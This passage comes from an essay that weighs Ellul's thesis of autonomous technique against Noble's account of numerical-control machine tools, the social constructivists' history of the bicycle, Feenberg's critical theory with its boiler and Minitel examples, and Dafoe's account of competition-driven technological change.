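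Ellul also used a forecast against Coriat. He wrote that classical capitalism had been "losing every contest" and steadily weakening for half a century, because technologies were developing towards socialism. But within a few years Margaret Thatcher's government was selling off state industries, and by the early 1990s most of the Soviet bloc had given up central planning. Noble had meant his book as a contribution to a rising labour movement, but he recalled that the movement's promise had "utterly vanished" by the time he finished it. Marxists were no better at forecasting. In *Late Capitalism* (1972), the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel described a contradiction in capitalism that was taking "an explosive form".

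Ellul's fallback, in a passage that Holford and Saives translate, is that capitalism is historically outdated and that it wouldn't matter if it lasted another century. If that is true, capitalism's survival doesn't refute him, but he also can't use its weakening as evidence against Coriat.

### Noble's machine tools

To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which efficiency favoured one machine and managers' interests favoured another. Noble, a Marxist, thought he had found one in American metalworking. He is also one of the few Marxists whose objection to Ellul himself is on record, though the evidence is slight. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture* by a former student, recalls that Noble's MIT seminar of 1979–80 considered Ellul "too pessimistic". Noble's *Forces of Production* has no index entry for Ellul, but its preface rejects a belief close to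 the autonomy thesis, that technology is an autonomous process moving "along a singular path".

After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways of running a lathe or milling machine from a tape, both of which seemed likely to save skilled labour. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from the drawing and coded them as instructions, so the machinist had no part in making the tape.

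In 1947, General Electric had a working record-playback system accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The company sold one, which was soon converted. Numerical control, which MIT developed with Air Force money, became the standard.

Noble's explanation relies heavily on what the engineers told him decades later. Earl Troup of General Electric said that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", whereas numerical control gave it to management, and he saw nothing wrong with that. His colleague Orrin Livingston remembered managers liking a system that let them write down what they wanted without arguing. The managers had reason to care about this, because in 1946 the company had lost a two-month strike at its Schenectady works to a union led by machinists.

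The most telling evidence comes from Ford, where a supervisor, Ralph Kuhn, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to program numerically controlled machines, then compared their work on three typical parts with the programming office's. The machinists' method cost 20 per cent as much and took a quarter of the time. Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn used it for a year and a half. Then, as contract talks approached, the union insisted that programming should stay with its members, and Ford ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method. The account of the experiment comes mainly from Kuhn himself, and three parts is a small sample. Both methods used numerical control, so the test bears on who should program the machines, not on which of the two systems was better.

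Noble also reports technical reasons for the defeat of record-playback. Recording and replaying each added errors, and aircraft makers wanted extreme accuracy. The Air Force was beginning to want shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. General Electric never demonstrated a finished system and approached only machine-tool builders, who had little wish to make their own designs obsolete. Noble answers that machinists could already do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs, and that engineers could have solved the other problems with the kind of money that numerical control received. That is plausible but untested, because nobody spent that money on record-playback.

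Historians disagreed sharply about the book. *David F. Noble* summarises the reviews. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. The labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, thought Noble's dogmatism did the thesis a disservice, and pointed out that the military and industry wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that Noble had neglected chronology and economic explanations. Alfred Chandler had already made a criticism that Ellul would have shared, that Noble's previous book ran together the "operational requirements of a technology and those of capitalism".

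B. Kuttner, a toolmaker who ran a company in Ann Arbor, also objected. He wrote to The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that small workshops had taken up numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that plants with more than a hundred employees owned 60 per cent of the machines, but he also thought Noble overstated the claim that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill. Kuttner's experience suggests that the same machine could leave a machinist in charge in one shop and not in another, though it does not explain why General Electric and Ford chose as they did.

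Record-playback did succeed in industrial robots. Unimation sold its first robot to General Motors in 1961, and shop-floor workers taught it by guiding its arm. The company's founder had looked into numerical control and found it far too expensive, so cost evidently limited how much control managers sought.

The case supports Coriat only in part. The Air Force, which was not seeking a profit, paid for much of the winning system, and Noble gives weight to engineers' taste for mathematical methods. The claim that firms choose machines for profit or for control is also loose, because a Marxist can explain a cheap choice by profit and an expensive one by control. To make the theory testable, Marxists would have to say beforehand which motive will decide the choice.

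Ford's decision is a problem for Ellul's automatism of technical choice. The company had a comparison showing that one method was cheaper and faster, and it dropped that method in a dispute with a union. Ellul could reply that keeping control of a workforce is itself a technique, and that Ford preferred the more efficient organization. But Noble reports no measurement by Ford showing that this organization was more efficient, and without one the reply is as circular as Ellul's treatment of state intervention. At General Electric, engineers could not call either record-playback or numerical control the most efficient system until someone decided which parts mattered most. The management writer John Diebold thought record-playback a very good answer for short production runs, while numerical control promised the complicated parts wanted by the Air Force, which was paying.

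## Constructivists and Feenberg on designs that could have been different

Noble found one case in which managers had turned down a workable machine. Since the 1980s, sociologists and historians of technology have argued more generally that almost every familiar machine once had rivals that would also have worked. Their research programme, social constructivism, explains a technology's form by the groups that fought over its design. It contradicts Ellul's automatism of technical choice.

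### The bicycle

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) took the programme's main rule from the sociology of science. Sociologists who follow the rule explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. In 1903, for example, a French physicist announced N-rays, which do not exist. A sociologist may not explain belief in N-rays by prejudice and belief in X-rays, which do exist, by the facts. Historians who apply the rule to machines cannot say that a design won because it worked best, since they still have to explain how people came to agree on what counted as working.

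Their example was the bicycle. The high-wheeler of the 1870s had pedals fixed directly to its front wheel, so each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once. A 60-inch wheel covered almost sixteen feet per turn, twice as far as a 30-inch wheel. Riders who wanted speed therefore wanted a huge front wheel, even though they sat high above the road and could easily pitch over the handlebars.

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* reports that producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists" all saw the high-wheeler differently. The athletic riders were mostly well-off men who cycled for sport, and the risk was part of the appeal. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that women had been restricted to tricycles because people thought it improper for them to ride high-wheelers, and that women cared most about safety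 and stability. Pinch and Bijker call this disagreement about what an object is "interpretative flexibility".

The safety bicycle of the 1880s had two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the rear one. Its small wheels shook the rider badly, and in 1888 John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not want such a cure and laughed at the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win races. The racers then accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, and the dispute was soon over. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure".

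In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg points out that the high-wheeler and the design that became the modern bicycle coexisted for years, and that neither was a stage in the other's development. The high-wheeler looks like a clumsy early step only in hindsight. In 1880 nobody could have said which design was more efficient without first saying whether a bicycle was for racing or for getting about. If people agree on the measure of efficiency only when the dispute ends, that measure cannot explain the outcome, but Ellul's automatism requires that it does.

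The bicycle example weakens Ellul's claim less than constructivists suppose, however. The length of the rider's legs limited the size of a high-wheeler's wheel, but a chain let makers gear up a small wheel to travel as far with each turn of the pedals as a large one would. With gearing and air tyres, the safety bicycle was faster as well as safer, so it was better by both groups' standards. The racers' rapid conversion looks a lot like automatism. Constructivists can still say that makers would have had much less reason to develop low bicycles and air tyres if racers had been their only customers. On that view, the groups influenced which problems engineers worked on, and efficiency determined which design won once the engineers had solved them.

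### Feenberg's theory and his charge against Ellul

Feenberg builds a political theory on this history. He distinguishes instrumental theories, which treat technology as a neutral tool for whatever purposes its users have, from substantive theories, which hold that technology carries its own values and remakes society. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, he names Ellul as a major substantive theorist. In his own "critical theory", Feenberg agrees with Ellul that technology is not neutral, but he traces a technology's values to the people who had power over its design, so other people could give it different values.

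The theory depends on underdetermination, the point that technical criteria alone usually leave engineers with several workable designs, so social factors decide between them. The problem may also change while people are solving it. The air-filled tyre, for example, was meant to reduce vibration but became a way to make racing bicycles faster. Feenberg thinks such changes are more conclusive evidence than the choice between designs, though harder to grasp.

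Feenberg's term for what decides between designs is the "technical code", meaning the social interests built into the standards for judging them. The assembly line counts as progress where managers need to set the pace for workers with no stake in the firm, but Feenberg argues that people in an economy of workers' cooperatives would not have seen it as an advance. Once everyone accepts a code, they stop noticing it and calculate efficiency within its limits. This explains what technique is efficient at better than Ellul does, because historians can look up who set a standard and who opposed it.

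Feenberg uses the term "democratic rationalization" for design changes won by the people a technology affects. He chose the phrase to contradict Max Weber, for whom rationalization meant growing control from above.

Feenberg criticizes Ellul and Heidegger for equating technology in general with the technologies that the West has developed in the last century. He considers those technologies "a particular feature of our society" and thinks that other modern societies could have different ones. He says that Ellul has mistaken one historical form of technology for its essence, and therefore leaves no room for reform and can offer only "a vaguely evoked spiritual renewal".

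The charge of essentialism fits Heidegger better than Ellul. Heidegger traced the problem back to Plato, and nearly all the detailed criticism in Feenberg's essay is about him. Ellul's "technical phenomenon" is historical, because he distinguishes it from the tool use of earlier peoples. But his monism means that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technique and reject the bad. If reformers have done that even a few times, he is wrong about modern technique, whether or not he was an essentialist.

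### Children, boilers and the Minitel

When the British Parliament debated a Factory Bill in 1844, Lord Ashley wanted shorter hours for women and children. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, argued for the factory owners that a shorter day would leave machinery idle before it had paid for itself, and that with foreign competitors so close "such a step would be fatal". Feenberg reports that owners treated child labor as a requirement of the machines. Parliament limited hours anyway, and the ruin they predicted did not follow. Children went to school and grew up more skilled and disciplined, and designers came to take that skill for granted.

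Feenberg simplifies this story too much. The 1844 Act limited children under thirteen to six and a half hours a day, but it also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight, and some children worked half-time in the mills until after the First World War. Machinery changed a lot in those decades, so it is hard to say how many children left because of the law rather than because the mills no longer needed them. Still, Ellul said that deciding against a technological imperative would be ruinous. Parliament decided against what manufacturers sincerely believed to be one, and the British cotton industry kept growing until 1913.

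The history of steamboat boilers gives Feenberg stronger evidence. After several deadly explosions in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to design safer boilers. The Franklin Institute sent Congress a detailed report in 1837. Boilermakers and steamboat owners objected to the cost, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. By then, steamboat accidents had killed 5,000 people. After the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically.

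Feenberg argues that Congress would hardly have needed to legislate on boilers if technical logic had been enough to make them safe. This answers a follower of Ellul who might say that a boiler that explodes is simply a bad boiler, and that engineers would have improved it anyway. Before Congress changed the standard of efficiency, it left out most of the cost of a passenger's death, so owners who kept the cheaper design were not being irrational.

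The 1852 law also set up a federal service to inspect boilers and license engineers, and inspection and licensing are techniques in Ellul's sense. Congress redirected one technology by adding to technique as a whole. Elwell makes much the same point about reform movements. This is a serious drawback for someone who objects to technique as such, but it would not have troubled the passengers, who wanted protection from being scalded.

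Feenberg's French example is the Minitel, a small terminal that the state telephone company began supplying to its subscribers in the early 1980s so that they could consult databases. The company made it look like part of the telephone because it worried that something resembling office equipment would frighten people. Some users decided they should be able to talk to one another on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, companionship and sex. By the late 1990s France had about nine million terminals.

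The users changed what the network was for, against the intentions of its engineers. But the company charged for time on the line and profited from the chat, so the case does not show that users can prevail when the owners stand to lose. Feenberg's comparison with AIDS patients is better evidence that users can overcome resistance. Doctors had restricted access to experimental drugs in order to protect patients. Many patients already belonged to gay-rights networks, which they used to campaign until the medical authorities gave way. But they were demanding more medical technique, and Ellul would have expected them to get it.

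Feenberg argues more generally that a clever design can often meet several demands at once, whereas economists tend to assume that more safety or cleaner air must mean less output. In his view, the extra cost lasts only until engineers find that design, and people then forget that there was ever a conflict. He gives the example of the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. But his examples show at most that this happens often. Reformers cannot know in advance that engineers will find such a design, and the people who pay during the search may not be those who benefit.

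### Whether citizens can steer

Ellul's defenders answer that Feenberg has misdescribed him, that Ellul predicted this turn in scholarship, and that praise for democratization strengthens the ideology he was criticizing. The prediction proves little, since an author who expects disagreement may still be wrong. The point about ideology is stronger, because safer boilers made steamboats more acceptable, and a public that expects a technical fix for every harm has less reason to refuse any technology.

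Ellul came closest to answering Feenberg directly in *The Technological System*, where he criticized Jürgen Habermas. Habermas had proposed that citizens should decide in free public discussion what they want technical power to do. Ellul objected that citizens cannot master every subject. Someone who has studied nuclear reactors well enough to judge them will know little about pesticides or drug trials. He added that the state, which would have to direct technology, is itself shaped by technique.

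The objection about files assumes that every citizen must judge every question. In Feenberg's account, a public forms around a single issue because it affects them, then turns to experts for help. His later essay *Critical Constructivism* describes how residents of Flint, Michigan, noticed that their water looked and smelled foul, and a scientist who tested it told them that it contained lead. They did not have to master water chemistry. But this process works best for harms that people can see, smell or trace to a source. Feenberg also admits that the public almost always steps in after a technology is in use, and that it can be badly wrong, as in the campaign against vaccines. Ellul's objection therefore still largely holds for slow or hidden harms, and for decisions that engineers made decades earlier.

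His point about the state is weaker. Congress took so long to regulate boilers partly because it hesitated to interfere with private property, a hesitation that came from law and politics. The state depended on engineers for information, but it could still overrule the owners once enough voters demanded safety.

Winner, who is more sympathetic to Ellul, criticized constructivists on different grounds. In his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, he complained that they explain where designs come from but neglect what the designs then do to people. He also asked about groups that never had a voice, since a historian who reconstructs a dispute from the groups that took part will miss anyone they kept out. Women appear in the history of the bicycle partly because makers hoped to sell to them, but people without money or votes might not appear at all.

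Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, likewise accept that a design could have been different but fault the constructivist approach for neglecting unequal power. Neither criticism supports Ellul's automatism, because if powerful groups kept others out, somebody was making decisions. But a design could have been different even if most people had no say in it.

Feenberg has moved some way towards these critics, and also towards Ellul. In *Critical Constructivism* he says that constructivists cannot easily explain differences in power. He accepts that technology kept managers in charge under communism as well as capitalism, and that engineers generally choose on rational grounds. He reconciles this with his theory through "operational autonomy", the freedom of managers to make technical choices without answering to workers or neighbours. Managers choose rationally,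 but from the designs that preserve this freedom. He says that the machines the Soviet Union copied brought the Western form of control with them.

He has also revised his vocabulary. He used to divide technical work into "primary" and "secondary instrumentalization", and many readers took him to mean that engineers first build a device and society then gives it a meaning. Since 2017 he has called these aspects "causal" and "cultural functionalization", and he insists that they occur together. He has withdrawn the suggestion that capitalism strips technology of its social side, and now says that capitalism replaces many traditional meanings with new ones. He still holds that technology has no fixed path.

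### Open designs and a fixed direction

Competition between states, which helps to explain why the Soviet Union copied Western industry, could also reconcile Ellul with the constructivists, because it may set the overall direction of change while leaving individual designs open. In 1880 nobody could have known what bicycles would look like a century later, but people could reasonably have expected travel to get faster. Ellul's claim was about the whole ensemble of techniques, so showing that individual designs could have been different does little to undermine it.

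Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, published the most developed version of this argument in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He began his doctorate in a constructivist department at Cornell, where he learned that technological determinism was a straw man. He came to think that constructivists' close studies of decisions worked for the history of a single machine but could not explain long trends. His examples of such trends include the rapid return of Germany and Japan to their pre-war paths of economic growth, and Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. He also finds it hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

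Dafoe calls his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". It begins with a technology that would make its users richer or better armed. Most groups may prefer to ignore it, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must follow or lose resources to that group. Over time, the societies that declined the technology either change or shrink. Technology only opens a door, Dafoe says, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Milner and Solstad support him in *Technological Change and the International System*, a systematic study of how states adopt technology. They argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption because those leaders fear attack or coercion.

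Ellul said that governments that defy technique come to ruin, but he never properly explained how. In Dafoe's account, their rivals ruin them. This account does not require treating technique as an agent or finding a single measure of efficiency for every field, because only an advantage over competitors matters. It is also easier to test than Ellul's theory, because it implies that pressure to adopt a technology should be strong where rivals are close and the advantage is large, and weak elsewhere.

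Japan's history illustrates both halves of that prediction. Its rulers restricted gunmaking in the seventeenth century and suffered little for it, since they faced no serious invader for two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades. Competition eventually led Japan to rearm, but only after several generations.

Dafoe's mechanism, competition between countries, does not cover everything that Ellul meant by technique. For example, a country will not fall to its neighbours because its people are unmethodical about friendship. Competition also leaves much of design open, since a country may need cotton mills to keep up with its rivals without needing eight-year-olds to work in them. Moore's law is doubtful evidence too, because chip makers used it as a shared target and planned their investments around it. Dafoe's argument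 would become circular if "advantage" came to mean whatever the survivors had.

Rivals can also change what competition rewards. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. This gave governments that might have gained by staying out a commercial reason to join.

Constructivists object that calling a technology inevitable, as some people do with artificial general intelligence, takes away citizens' sense that they could choose otherwise. Dafoe answers that reformers need to know where competition will undo their efforts so they can work elsewhere. Feenberg's example of steamboat boilers supports Dafoe's point. A single owner who paid for thicker boiler walls might have lost business to cheaper boats, but the 1852 law applied to all American owners, so careful owners no longer had to compete with careless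 ones.
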